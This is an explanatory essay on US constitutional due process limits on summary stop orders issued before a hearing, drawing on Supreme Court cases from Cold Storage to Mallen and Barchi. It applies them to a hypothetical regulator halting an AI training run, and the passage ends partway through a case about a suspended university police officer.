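# Due process limits on summary stop orders issued without a prior hearing

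## What is a summary stop order, and what does due process normally require first?

A summary stop order is a government agency's order that halts an activity before its target has had a hearing. "Summary" refers to the short procedure beforehand, and the halt itself may last a day or many months. US agencies have long used such orders against restaurants, doctors, banks and nuclear plants, and lawmakers have proposed a similar power that would let a regulator stop the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model.

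The Virginia Administrative Code's *Summary suspension of a permit* is a typical grant of this power. The director may suspend a food establishment's permit on finding that its continued operation is a substantial and imminent threat to public health, and the permit holder must then stop food operations immediately. *Camuglia v. The City of Albuquerque*, a federal appeals court opinion (Hartz, 2006), describes a suspension in practice. In February 2003 a city inspector returned to a restaurant he had cited for cockroaches the day before. He found a contractor spraying pesticide while, by his account, people walked in and out and food and tables lay uncovered. He consulted his supervisor and they suspended the permit. He restored the permit the next day, after staff had thrown out the exposed food and cleaned the surfaces. Under the city's ordinance, the owner had five working days to request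 a hearing, and the city then had five working days to hold it.

A stop order is summary when the agency issues it before the target has had a hearing. Other measures can reach the same conduct. A fine takes money for a breach but leaves the business running. A final order may impose the same halt, but the agency issues it only after the target has seen the charges and answered them. A court injunction comes from a judge, whom the agency must persuade even when seeking a brief restraining order without the other side being heard. A general rule binds everyone who fits its description, without naming anyone. Statutory labels don't help much in telling these measures apart. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, a copy of the general US statute on how agencies act and how courts review them (the APA), uses the single word "sanction" for fines, seizures and licence suspensions.

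### The Due Process Clause

That timing departs from what the Constitution usually requires. Alexander explains in *The Relationship Between Procedural Due Process and Substantive Constitutional Rights* that the Fifth Amendment's due process clause applies to the federal government and the Fourteenth's to the states. Each forbids the government to deprive any person of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts treat the two clauses alike in deciding who must get a hearing and when, so cases about school boards and liquor boards also bear on a federal AI regulator.

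Companies can invoke the protection too. The plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915) was an investment company, and the justices decided its claim without questioning its right to bring one. (The APA's definition of "person" also names corporations, but that definition governs only the APA.)

The Due Process Clause requires fair procedure only when officials deprive someone of a "liberty" or "property" interest. *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court opinion reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), restates this limit. Property here includes more than land and goods; Eldridge's was his continued disability benefit. Courts usually look for such an interest outside the Constitution, in a statute, a contract or state law that gives a person a firm claim officials cannot withdraw at will.

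James Loudermill, a school security guard in Cleveland, had a claim of this kind to his job because Ohio law allowed his dismissal only for cause. In 1980 the school board discovered that he had a 1968 conviction for grand larceny, although he had said on his application that he had no felony record. The board dismissed him by letter for dishonesty without asking for his side. He later explained that he had thought the conviction was for a misdemeanour. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employee in his position must have a chance to respond before the dismissal takes effect.

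The required prior hearing is modest. The employer must give oral or written notice of the charges, explain its evidence, and let the employee respond in person or in writing. This is an initial check that there are reasonable grounds for the charges, with a full hearing to follow. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but thought this too little where witnesses contradict each other. He would have let employees cross-examine them before their wages stopped. The majority answered that more procedure would intrude too far on the government's interest in quickly removing an unsatisfactory employee. In a footnote, the majority accepted that a hearing afterwards is enough in some situations, and summary stop orders depend on that exception.

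Two other parts of the opinion matter for anyone drafting an AI statute. First, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a legislature may decline to create a property right, but once it has created one, the Constitution determines what procedure is adequate for ending it. The Court rejected the school boards' argument that the legislature may also set that procedure, so that the employee must take "the bitter with the sweet". Second, the Court saw value in a prior hearing even when nobody disputes the facts, because the official may still have a choice about what to do. For example, an AI developer might accept every measurement in a regulator's file and still have a good argument that disconnecting the system from the internet would remove the danger without a halt.

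### The Mathews test and a suspended restaurant licence

Courts use the Mathews test to decide how much procedure the Clause requires and whether it must come before the deprivation. A court considers the private interest that the government's action will affect, and the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistaken deprivation, along with the probable value of any additional safeguard. It weighs these against the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguard would require.

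Eldridge lost under this test. Before his payments stopped, the state agency had written to him with its reasons for thinking his disability had ended and had invited him to send more information. He wanted a hearing with live evidence before the payments stopped. The justices thought such a hearing would add little, because disability decisions depend mostly on medical reports, and that a wrong decision would cause less hardship than it would for people on welfare, whose benefits depend on financial need. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), they had required a full evidentiary hearing before officials cut off welfare. The test attaches no numbers to its three parts, and the outcome depends a good deal on how a judge describes each one.

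Kaplan (2020) worked through all three parts in *The Cloister East, Inc. v. New York State Liquor Authority*, which concerned a Manhattan restaurant during the COVID-19 pandemic. Shortly after midnight on 7 August 2020, a state investigator and sheriff's officers entered the Cloister Café and recorded 33 alleged violations. Their videos appeared to show dozens of customers, most of them without masks, drinking in a tented space. At about three that afternoon, the Liquor Authority's board held an emergency meeting without telling the owners and suspended the restaurant's liquor licence. New York law ordinarily requires written charges and a hearing with lawyers and evidence before a suspension. The board relied instead on a statute for cases in which public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires emergency action".

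The judge readily found the private interest compelling, since alcohol carries high margins and draws diners who also buy food. But he did not accept that the suspension would close the restaurant permanently. The owners had produced no financial statements or tax returns, and their own figures showed sales of about $6,894 a day in July 2020, up from $2,739 a year earlier, a rise they could not convincingly explain. A court will probably ask for the same kind of records from a developer who claims that a halt will ruin it.

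The government also had a strong interest. The virus had killed tens of thousands of New Yorkers, and the evidence before the board gave it reason to want the gatherings stopped at once. But Kaplan found it difficult to see what harm would have come from telling the owners about the online meeting or accepting a brief written statement.

That left the risk of error. The board had looked only at material from its own side, which consisted of investigators' reports, photographs and a news article about "pandemic parties". The judge wrote that if the process had ended there, there would have been little question that the board had violated due process. But the owners could go straight to a New York state court, which could take written evidence, try disputed facts and grant a stay, suspending the order while the case went on. He gave no weight to the board's informal practice of reconsidering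 suspensions on request, because no rule described it, and he doubted that the slower proceeding to revoke the licence would have been enough. Because the state court was open to the owners immediately, he found them unlikely to win on this claim and refused to order the licence's return.

The reasoning is open to challenge because the test seems to favour requiring a few hours' notice if giving it would not have burdened the board, whatever review came later. Another judge could reach the opposite result on the same facts, particularly if a wrongful halt would do damage that no later ruling could repair. The decision also came at a preliminary stage, and the judge only assumed that a liquor licence is property. In the Albuquerque case, the inspector conceded that the food permit was property, so neither court had to rule on the question.

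The Albuquerque owner made a different argument. He accepted that the city could close a restaurant without a prior hearing when there was a real danger, but said there was none in his case, so he should have had a hearing first. Hartz rejected this because a hearing exists to find out whether the official was right, so its timing cannot depend on the answer. Courts instead ask what procedure suits this kind of case in general. An inspector's mistake may violate some other law, but it does not by itself mean that holding an otherwise permissible hearing after the closure violates procedural due process.

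### A rule for everyone and an order for one firm

These requirements apply to action against a particular person or company. In *Bi-Metallic*, Colorado officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent, and a company that owned land there objected that it had not been given a hearing first. Justice Holmes wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give each of them a direct voice, and that they are protected by their power, "immediate or remote", over those who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), in which the city had charged a small group of landowners for paving their streets. Those landowners had a right to a hearing because each was affected on individual grounds.

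Suppose a federal agency, acting under a valid statute, bans all training runs above a certain amount of computation for six months. (A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model.) Under *Bi-Metallic*, no developer has a constitutional right to its own hearing, though the APA may require the agency to publish a proposal and take comments. If the agency instead orders one company to halt one run because the model behaved dangerously in a test, that company is in the position of the Denver landowners. *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing* (Zoldan, 2023) sets out the best-known explanation for the difference, which comes from the administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis. The party concerned knows best, and can best rebut, facts about who did what, when and why. A single developer has no such advantage on general facts that inform policy, such as how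 risk grows with the scale of training.

The difficulty is that very few companies train the largest models. Zoldan describes a boundary that courts struggle to draw in hard cases. In *Harris v. Riverside* (1990), a county revised its zoning plan knowing that the change would block one person's planned use of his land, and a federal appeals court held that he had a right to an individual hearing. But in *Anaconda v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), an appeals court did not treat the fact that a measure affected only one company as conclusive. The APA's wording does not settle the question, since it defines a "rule" to include statements of "particular applicability", and judges largely follow the constitutional cases instead.

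A moratorium is therefore probably a rule if its threshold rests on general evidence and applies to any developer that crosses it, even if only four or five firms are close to doing so. If the agency picks the threshold in the week when one known run is about to cross it, the moratorium looks much more like an order, and the agency should expect a court to treat it as one.

### What a developer could claim in a training run

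The AI models at issue consist largely of numbers called weights. During a training run, thousands of chips repeatedly process data, measure the model's errors and adjust the weights slightly, often for weeks or months. The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which the run can resume. A halt therefore erases only the work done since the latest checkpoint, and an order that allows time for a final save need not destroy anything. The developer still loses time, pays for idle chips and may lose a lead over competitors, and these losses grow the longer the order stays in force.

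Under the Due Process Clause, the developer must tie such losses to a protected interest. Chips it owns are plainly property, although a halt leaves them in its possession and forbids only one use. If it rents computing capacity, its claim rests on the rental contract, and it may have other contracts to deliver a model by a certain date. It could rely on trade-secret law to claim the weights as property. An order that leaves every checkpoint intact only suspends the use of that property. A court would surely demand more before allowing an order to erase the weights, which would end that use permanently.

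If a statute required a licence to train, the developer's position would be closest to that in the restaurant cases. The developer would have a firm property claim like Loudermill's if the agency could suspend the licence only after finding a cause specified in the statute, but might have no property in the licence if the statute left suspension entirely to the agency's discretion.

The liberty to carry on a business is a less certain basis for a due process claim. ChanRobles' *Substantive Due Process* quotes a school segregation case in which the Supreme Court said liberty extends to "the full range of conduct which the individual is free to pursue". That language is broad, but the dispute was very different, and a company that must pause one training run can still sell its existing models and train others. A developer would do better to rely first on its property and contracts. A court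 might well assume that those interests are protected, as Kaplan did with the liquor licence, and go straight to whether the agency could act before hearing the company.

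## When may the government act first and hear objections later?

For more than a century, US courts have let officials act before a hearing when waiting would expose the public to the harm the officials want to prevent. This emergency exception developed through disputes over spoiled food, troubled banks and mislabelled vitamins, some of which involved only a slight emergency.

### Poultry, banks and vitamins

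On 2 October 1906, Chicago health officials demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage company, saying the meat was unfit to eat and they would destroy it. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy such food at once, without a hearing for the owner. The company refused, saying the poultry was wholesome and would keep for three months. The officials then stopped the company's entire business, letting no goods in or out of the warehouse and threatening to arrest anyone who tried to move them.

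In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that let the city seize and destroy unfit food. The justices thought the city could remove food that might poison people before giving the owner a hearing. The hearing would come in a lawsuit against the officials, who would have to prove to a jury that the company's poultry had been unfit. The company's lawyer objected that the officials would by then have destroyed the evidence of its condition. The Court did not reply directly, beyond placing the burden of proof on the officials.

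Justice Peckham was much less tolerant of the order that stopped the whole warehouse, which he said seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The company had chosen not to press the point, so his remark does not bind later courts. But a company would probably quote it against a regulator who shut an entire data centre over one training run.

The bank cases involve no physical danger. The Richland State Bank in Georgia closed in July 1926, and state law made its stockholders liable for its debts to depositors. The Superintendent of Banks notified each stockholder of an assessment equal to the full par value of their shares. If they did not pay, he could issue an execution, an order enforceable against their property, which also placed a lien on that property from the day he issued it. The stockholders complained that no court had heard them first. Holmes (1928), in *Coffin Brothers & Company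 v. Bennett*, upheld the procedure because a stockholder could file an affidavit disputing the debt and get a trial, and because people who buy bank stock take on the liability that comes with it. Although depositors stood to lose money, he did not rely on any emergency, so the case is weak support for an emergency power. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless cited it as an example of such a power in *Sniadach v. Family Finance Corp.* (1969).

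Timing mattered more in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). On 20 May 1946, federal regulators replaced the managers of the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association with a conservator, who took possession at once and without notice. The regulators later charged, among other things, that a director had unlawfully removed a $50,000 cashier's check while examiners were inspecting the association. The association had fourteen days to demand a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court called taking control before a hearing "a drastic procedure" but allowed it, because a bank cannot keep its credit while regulators investigate it. A prior hearing could have caused the collapse that the regulators feared.

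Justice Jackson, who wrote the opinion, also relied on the history and customs of banking, in which supervisors had almost always acted this way. An AI regulator could not cite such a history. Jackson was careful not to rule out a remedy against officials who destroy a bank's credit maliciously and without cause.

The exception was broadest in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950). The company sold Nutrilite, a food supplement that nobody alleged was harmful. Federal officials objected to its sales booklet, since an early version claimed that Nutrilite cured or greatly helped ailments from hay fever to deafness. The government seized shipments eleven times between September and December 1948. Each seizure was based on an official's finding, made without a hearing, of probable cause to believe the labelling was misleading. The company could then contest each seizure in court, before a jury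 if it wanted one, and could have the cases joined in a single trial.

The U.S. Supreme Court found that later trial sufficient. It reasoned that false claims can injure the public even when the product is harmless, and that Congress could choose to stop sales while the courts decided the dispute. Jackson dissented. He thought the majority had failed to address the trial court's findings that officials brought the many cases to harass the company and that no emergency justified them, since the department had known of the product for years.

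### The three conditions in Fuentes v. Shevin

In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court looked back over these decisions and found three features common to the seizures it had allowed:

- The seizure was directly necessary to secure an important governmental or general public interest.
- There was a special need for very prompt action.
- A government official, applying the standards of a narrowly drawn statute, had decided that the seizure was necessary and justified in the particular case.

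The challenged Florida and Pennsylvania laws met none of these conditions. They allowed a seller who claimed that a customer had defaulted to post a bond and have officials take back a stove or a bed before any hearing. Only private gain was at stake, the seller did not have to show that the customer might hide or destroy the goods, and no official checked whether the claim had merit.

The customers could recover their goods within three days by posting their own bond, but the justices held that even a temporary loss is a deprivation. Therefore, if an agency halts a developer's run for a week, the developer does not have to show a permanent loss, though the length of the halt may affect what kind of hearing the developer gets.

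A judge's involvement can partly make up for the lack of a prior hearing. In *Mitchell v. W.T. Grant* (1974), the Court upheld a Louisiana procedure that, like those in *Fuentes*, let a seller have goods seized before a hearing. Justice White, writing for the Court, distinguished *Fuentes* because a judge controlled the Louisiana process from beginning to end.

### Immediate cessation orders at coal mines

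*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) is the closest Supreme Court precedent for halting a training run because, unlike the cases above, it involved a regulator ordering a business to stop work under a modern safety statute. Congress passed that statute, the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, with disasters like the one near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, in mind. A dam holding back coal waste collapsed there in 1972, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless.

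The Act requires the Secretary of the Interior to order an immediate halt to all or part of a mining operation when a federal inspection reveals a serious enough danger. The U.S. Supreme Court described this as a violation of the Act or the operation's permit that immediately endangers public health or safety, or that is causing or is reasonably likely to cause "significant, imminent environmental harm". The current text in the U.S. Code also covers a dangerous condition or practice that breaks no rule. For a less serious violation, the Secretary must give the operator a reasonable time to correct it, and orders a halt only if the operator fails to do so.

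Judges disagreed about inspectors' power to stop a mine without a prior hearing. Williams (1979), a federal district judge in Virginia, found that it denied due process because a mine could be stopped for 30 days without notice or a hearing. A year later, a Tennessee court reached the opposite conclusion in *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia v. Andrus* (Environmental Law Reporter). It reasoned that the government takes no physical control of a mine when it temporarily halts a dangerous activity there. The same argument would apply to a stop order that let a developer keep its chips and checkpoints.

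Before the Virginia dispute reached the Supreme Court, the district court ruled that the Act lacked objective criteria. Its main evidence was that inspectors had issued three immediate cessation orders against one company, which lost a significant amount of money before it won all three appeals within the agency. The court barred further orders of this kind until Congress amended the Act. It also held that even an amended law must require a response to operators' requests for temporary relief within 24 hours, instead of the five days Congress had allowed.

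The U.S. Supreme Court reversed on both points. It started from the definitions, which tie danger to time. A danger to the public is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the permit area before the operator can correct the problem. For death or serious injury, an inspector asks whether a rational person would accept exposure to the danger for as long as the correction takes. The Secretary's regulations used the same method for the environment. Harm was "imminent" if it might reasonably be expected before the end of the time that an inspector would otherwise allow for repairs, and "significant" if it was appreciable and not immediately reparable. The justices thought these standards, if anything, more specific than others that had survived challenge, such as "unsafe or unfit to manage" in the savings and loan case. (The definition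 of imminent danger that the FMSHRC, the federal commission that reviews mine-safety disputes, reproduces from a separate mine-safety law works in the same way.)

The Court held that the reversal of the inspectors' three mistaken orders was evidence that review worked. Any regulatory programme will produce errors, and one company's bad experience cannot settle the constitutional question of whether the statutory procedure is incapable of giving due process. This answer is a little too easy, since the company had still lost the money. In a footnote, the Court conceded that a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action might change the analysis, but said that three reversals fell far short of proving one.

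When a stop order is issued without a prior hearing, much depends on the later review. Under *Title 30* of the U.S. Code, a mine operator can ask the Secretary in writing, with detailed reasons, for temporary relief, and the Secretary must decide within five days of receiving the request. He may lift the order only after a hearing near the mine at which all parties can speak. The operator must show a substantial likelihood of winning the full review, and lifting the order must not endanger the public or cause significant, imminent environmental harm. If the Secretary refuses, the operator can ask a federal court for relief on similar conditions. Applying for review does not suspend the order, so the mine stays shut in the meantime. The full review should produce a written decision within 30 days, and the order lapses after 30 days unless the agency holds a public hearing at or near the site.

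The justices saw no reason to replace five days with 24 hours. Five days was a maximum, nobody had shown that the wait had injured a particular operator, and there was no evidence that the agency could work faster. (How long the wait may last is a separate problem, on which the main authority is *FDIC v. Mallen*, from 1988.)

*Hodel* was also a challenge to the statute itself, and the result can change if the procedures later fail in practice. In *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985), as reported in the Environmental Law Reporter, the Secretary missed the five-day deadline, and a federal court held that it would be futile for the company to keep pursuing remedies within the agency.

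### Why Good's house was different

In January 1985, Hawaii police searched James Daniel Good's home and found about 89 pounds of marijuana. He pleaded guilty to a state drug offence. In August 1989, four and a half years after the search, the federal government moved to take the house and its four acres because he had used them to commit a drug crime. A magistrate judge heard only the government's side and issued a warrant. Officials seized the property three days later without telling Good. His tenants stayed but had to pay their $900 monthly rent to the US Marshal.

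In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that Good should have had notice and a hearing before the government seized his home. Justice Kennedy applied the Mathews test. Control of a home is a weighty private interest. The risk of error was high because the magistrate had considered only whether there was probable cause to connect the property with a crime, and did not have to consider defences such as an owner's innocence. The government also stood to profit. In 1990 the Attorney General had urged prosecutors to increase forfeitures to meet a $470 million budget projection.

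Kennedy then weighed only the government's specific interest in seizing the house before the hearing, not its general interest in forfeiting drug property. Here that specific interest was almost nil. The Court had allowed officials to seize a yacht without warning in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974) because an owner with warning could sail it away. But land "cannot abscond". The government could prevent a sale by filing a public notice of the lawsuit, prevent damage with a restraining order, and deal with further drug crime through ordinary search and arrest warrants. Good was entitled to a hearing before final judgment anyway, so holding it before the seizure would have added almost nothing to the government's burden.

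The opinion allows the government to claim an emergency only if it shows that less restrictive measures would not be enough. This is a more demanding test than any in the Chicago or Nutrilite cases, and it would apply naturally to a regulator that halts a run when a narrower order would have removed the danger. Good's known guilt made no difference, because the guilty are also entitled to fair procedure. The magistrate's warrant did not justify the seizure either, so an agency that had time to hold a hearing cannot count on replacing it with approval from a judge who heard only the agency's side.

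The U.S. Supreme Court had earlier refused the exception in *Sniadach*, where Wisconsin law let a creditor freeze part of a worker's wages before the worker could dispute the debt. The Court saw no situation that called for special protection of the creditor, and the statute was not narrowly drawn to deal with one. In a 1975 case from Georgia, the Court corrected a state court that had treated *Sniadach* as a special rule for wages.

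### A grave harm that is months away

Suppose a developer has begun a six-month training run. The regulator has strong evidence that the finished model would help people make a pathogen capable of killing millions, and equally strong evidence that no checkpoint from the first four months will have that ability. The developer could see the evidence and reply within ten days, and stopping the run would take an hour. May the regulator stop the run today and hold the hearing afterwards?

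A lawyer for the regulator would first cite *North American Cold Storage*, where the company argued that its barrels of poultry would keep for three months, leaving ample time for a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the need for a hearing was largely a matter for the legislature, that a hearing might drag on indefinitely, and that guarding the barrels would cost money and might fail. *Ewing* seems to help the regulator even more. There the Court wrote that a right to a prior hearing does not arise merely because danger is "more apparent or immediate" in one case than in another. The lawyer would argue that if Congress could dispense with a hearing over a misleading vitamin booklet, it can surely do so over a pathogen. The lawyer would also argue that the *Mathews* test favors the regulator, because millions of lives outweigh the weeks any developer would lose.

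The developer's lawyer would answer that both cases involved a risk that already existed. The poultry might have kept for three months, but someone could have moved it out of the warehouse and sold it that afternoon. Customers were buying Nutrilite every day. In the training case, nobody can misuse the dangerous model during the ten days, because it does not yet exist. *Fuentes* lists the need for speed separately from the importance of the public interest, so even a very important public interest cannot make up for a lack of urgency. Kennedy's opinion in *Good* also attributed the old cases, including the one about Chicago's food, to "executive urgency".

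A little arithmetic clarifies the disagreement. Let *p* be the chance that the harm occurs, or becomes unavoidable, because the regulator waits for a hearing, and let *H* be the size of the harm. The expected harm from hearing the developer first is then *p* × *H*. If *H* is a million deaths and *p* is one in ten thousand, the expected harm is 100 deaths, and few judges would insist on the hearing. If *p* is zero, the expected harm is zero however large *H* is. Courts do not do this calculation, but it is close to what Kennedy meant by the government's interest in acting before the hearing. When the possible harm is graver, a regulator can act first on a lower probability, but it still has to show some probability that waiting would lead to the harm.

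On the facts as stated, the developer has the better argument, because the regulator can give notice, hear the reply, and still stop the run with more than three months to spare.

Small changes in the facts would reverse this. Forecasts of a model's abilities at a given point in training may be poor, and a regulator that honestly cannot rule out the ability appearing next week can present a real *p* to the court. If there were evidence that the developer would copy its checkpoints beyond the regulator's reach, notice might also increase the danger, as it could have in the bank and yacht cases. After *Good*, the regulator would have to explain why an order against copying them would not be enough. Claims that the evidence is too secret to disclose raise separate national security problems.

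The older cases remain a risk for the developer. *Good* concerned land and money, the vote was close, and *Hodel* cited both the poultry and the vitamin cases with approval. A judge faced with credible evidence of mass deaths might well defer to a legislature that had chosen not to require a prior hearing. The regulator would be unwise to rely on that deference when it could give ten days' notice without losing anything.

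## How soon must the hearing follow?

The Constitution sets no fixed deadline for the hearing that follows a summary stop order, which stays in force while the target waits. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a bank regulator up to 90 days to rule on a suspension, in large part because a grand jury had already examined the case against the banker. Nine years earlier, the Court had held that New York did not guarantee a quick enough hearing to a horse trainer suspended for only 15 days.

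### The president of a small Iowa bank

James Mallen was president and a director of the Farmers State Bank in Kanawha, Iowa, and the largest stockholder in the company that owned 92 per cent of it. On 10 December 1986, a federal grand jury indicted him for making false statements in 1982. The charges, as the district court summarised them in *Mallen v. Federal Deposit Insurance* (N.D. Iowa 1987), were that he had left two business interests out of a financial statement and had not told the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) about several loans. The FDIC insures bank deposits and supervised his bank.

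The FDIC suspended Mallen without a hearing. Its order, dated 20 January 1987 and served six days later, barred him from participating in the affairs of his own bank or any other FDIC-insured bank. The FDIC gave no reasons beyond the words of the statute, which allowed a suspension if his continued service "may pose a threat" to depositors' interests or "may threaten to impair public confidence in the bank". On 30 January his lawyer asked for an immediate hearing with live witnesses, and the FDIC scheduled one for 18 February. Mallen sued on 6 February, and O'Brien blocked the suspension the day before the hearing was due.

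Mallen had a right to that hearing only because an earlier banker had won one in court. When Congress created the suspension power in 1966, it provided no hearing before or after the suspension. In 1974 the FDIC used the power against the president of an Illinois bank who was under indictment for conspiracy to commit mail fraud. In *Feinberg v. FDIC* (1976), a three-judge federal court accepted that the agency could suspend him first, but held that it must then give him a prompt hearing where he could argue against the suspension. The judges were troubled by how much discretion the statute gave the agency, which had to decide whether the alleged crime involved dishonesty and could then choose, without any guidelines, whether to suspend. They suggested that a hearing might be unnecessary if every such indictment led automatically to suspension.

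Congress answered *Feinberg* in 1978 by adding the test about depositors and public confidence, along with a timetable. A suspended officer has 30 days to request a hearing in writing. The agency must hold it within 30 days of receiving the request, and must announce its decision within 60 days after the hearing, with reasons if the officer loses. The suspension continues throughout. (Bankers suspended under a neighbouring provision can ask a court for a stay within ten days, but Congress gave indicted officers no such route.)

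O'Brien thought the new timetable was too slow. By his count, the wait could reach 95 days because the FDIC's rules kept the record open for five days after the hearing. Federal law generally requires a criminal trial to start within 70 days, and Mallen's was set for 16 March, so the agency could wait for the verdict and never rule on the suspension. O'Brien thought this made the hearing a "toothless remedy". He also objected that the agency could refuse to hear live witnesses. The FDIC then offered a hearing on 9 March and a written decision by 8 April, but O'Brien rejected the offer because it came too late and would have distracted Mallen a week before his trial.

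The district judge rejected Mallen's claim to a hearing before the suspension, although he remarked that an agency which waited 48 days after the indictment had hardly acted swiftly. Mallen dropped that claim on appeal, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether the delay undermined the FDIC's case for suspending him before a hearing. A regulator that waits seven weeks to act on its evidence shouldn't assume that *Mallen* protects it.

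### Why the justices accepted 90 days

Justice Stevens, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court on 31 May 1988, reversed O'Brien's ruling. He agreed that an unjustified delay can become unconstitutional at some point. To decide when, a court considers the importance of the private interest and the harm the delay does to it, the government's justification for the delay and how that relates to its reason for acting, and the likelihood that the interim decision was mistaken.

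Mallen had a strong interest, since the suspension took away his livelihood. But Stevens thought it did little extra damage to his reputation, because he had already been indicted for a serious crime. Stevens added that a suspended officer benefits from a careful decision, as a rushed agency may resolve its doubts by leaving the suspension in place. That last argument is not very convincing, because Mallen had asked for speed and an officer who wants more time to prepare can request a later hearing under the statute.

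The government had a better justification for delay, because if depositors needed protection from an indicted banker on the first day, they would need it just as much on the fortieth. Letting him return before the agency had weighed the evidence would put them at risk again. Because the evidence might be extensive and the legal questions difficult, Congress could reasonably allow the agency 30 days to arrange a hearing and 60 more to decide.

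Those 90 days were a maximum. Mallen's hearing would have taken place 19 days after he asked for it, and the FDIC had told O'Brien that it could issue a written decision within another 30. Stevens said only that a 90-day wait would not always violate due process, and would be justified in "many cases, perhaps most". An AI regulator could not safely assume that it always has 90 days, particularly if it had finished its tests and was slow to schedule a hearing.

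### What the indictment added

Stevens described the low risk of error as perhaps the most significant point in the FDIC's favour. The risk was low because a grand jury had indicted Mallen. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that examines a prosecutor's evidence and decides whether there is probable cause to bring a charge. The two sides do not argue their cases before it, so its decision is no substitute for a hearing, but it is independent of the agency. That independence mattered because Mallen had allegedly deceived the FDIC itself.

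The U.S. Supreme Court gave two reasons why the indictment made a mistaken suspension unlikely. An independent body had found probable cause, which showed that the suspension was not arbitrary. The indictment was also public and would worry most depositors, whether or not the banker was guilty. The statute required the FDIC to find only that his presence "may" threaten confidence in the bank, and a charge of dishonesty would nearly always be enough.

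The same reasoning allowed the FDIC to act before any hearing. Stevens wrote that an important government interest may justify postponing the hearing in limited cases that demand prompt action, if there is "a substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted". A regulator that wants to halt a training run has a harder task. It will need some other source of assurance, because no grand jury will have considered whether the model is dangerous. If its statute requires an actual danger, it must also show more than public alarm.

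O'Brien's worry about the criminal trial did not persuade the justices. They reasoned that an acquittal would end the suspension and a conviction would strengthen the case for it, so an early trial merely gave Mallen another chance to clear himself. This answer omits a point the judges in *Feinberg* had made, that a criminal jury does not decide whether an officer's continued service would threaten the bank. Mallen's side argued that depositors would be worse off without him, and only the FDIC could consider that argument.

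The justices also declined to require live testimony in every case. The statute guaranteed written submissions and oral argument, and let the agency decide whether to hear witnesses. The FDIC's regional counsel had said that witnesses would be unnecessary, but the hearing officer had not yet ruled when Mallen sued. Stevens was willing to assume that some suspensions, even Mallen's, could not be fairly judged without witnesses. But he did not think the chance that a hearing officer might misuse this discretion was reason enough to strike down the statute.

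An agency could still lose a later case by refusing to hear a witness whose credibility was in dispute. Written reports may be enough when a developer and a regulator disagree about what test logs show, but an engineer whom the regulator accuses of deliberately switching off a safety monitor has a much stronger claim to testify.

### A suspension that ended before the hearing

On 22 June 1976, Be Alert, a horse trained by John Barchi, finished second in a harness race at Monticello Raceway in New York. A urine test found a drug in the horse's system. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. Under its rules, the state racing board presumed that the trainer of a drugged horse had either drugged it or failed to guard it properly, though the trainer could try to rebut this. On 8 July an official suspended Barchi's licence for 15 days, starting on 10 July.

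In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could suspend Barchi, a harness racing trainer, before a full hearing. The state had an important interest in honest racing, and it had probable cause because his horse had tested positive for a drug and state rules presumed the trainer responsible. The Court accepted the word of the state's own testing official, although it was "untested and not beyond error", so the assurance that a suspension is justified does not always have to come from an outside body. Barchi had also had more than one chance to give investigators his side before the suspension began.

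New York lost because its statute did not guarantee a prompt hearing after a suspension. The statute set no deadline for the hearing, gave the board up to 30 days after it to decide, and kept the suspension in force meanwhile. A trainer was as likely as not to serve the full 15-day suspension before the state had to prove anything. The justices saw little or no public interest in such a delay, and the state had suggested none. They held that Barchi should have been assured a hearing that would begin and end "without appreciable delay".

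Stevens later distinguished *Barchi* from *Mallen* on the ground that the trainer in *Barchi* might suffer the entire penalty before he was heard. The Constitution can allow a longer wait under an open-ended suspension than under a short one because a ruling on day 40 can still lift an open-ended order but comes too late to lift one that expired on day 15. If an AI regulator halted a training run for two weeks and scheduled the hearing for the third week, the developer could rely directly on *Barchi*. If the regulator instead halted the run until further notice, the developer would have to argue about the harm caused by each week of delay.

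Justice Brennan's separate opinion in *Barchi* would help with that argument. Three other justices joined it, including Justice Stevens, who wrote *Mallen* nine years later. Brennan noted that owners move their horses to another trainer as soon as a suspension begins, and often leave them there. When even a short suspension does lasting harm, he wrote, an initial deprivation "quickly becomes 'final'", so the full hearing must come either before the suspension or immediately after it. Developers could make a similar argument about customers who switch to a rival's model during a halt, but they would need evidence that those customers were unlikely to return.

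The government can take much longer to complete its review if it held a hearing before acting. James Loudermill, the Cleveland security guard, complained that he had waited nine months for a final decision on his dismissal, but the justices refused to treat a delay of that length as unconstitutional in itself. O'Brien distinguished Mallen's case because Mallen, unlike an employee in Loudermill's position, had no right to be heard before he lost his job. Even a brief exchange of letters before a stop order could therefore make a long review easier to defend.

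### When the charge is dropped

Richard Homar was a police officer at East Stroudsburg University in Pennsylvania. On 26 August 1992, state police arrested him in a drug raid and charged him with offences that included a felony. The university suspended him without pay the same day. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 1 September, but the university kept him suspended and did not hear his side until 18 September. At that meeting, officials did not tell him that the police had reported that he had confessed. They demoted him to groundskeeper a few days later.

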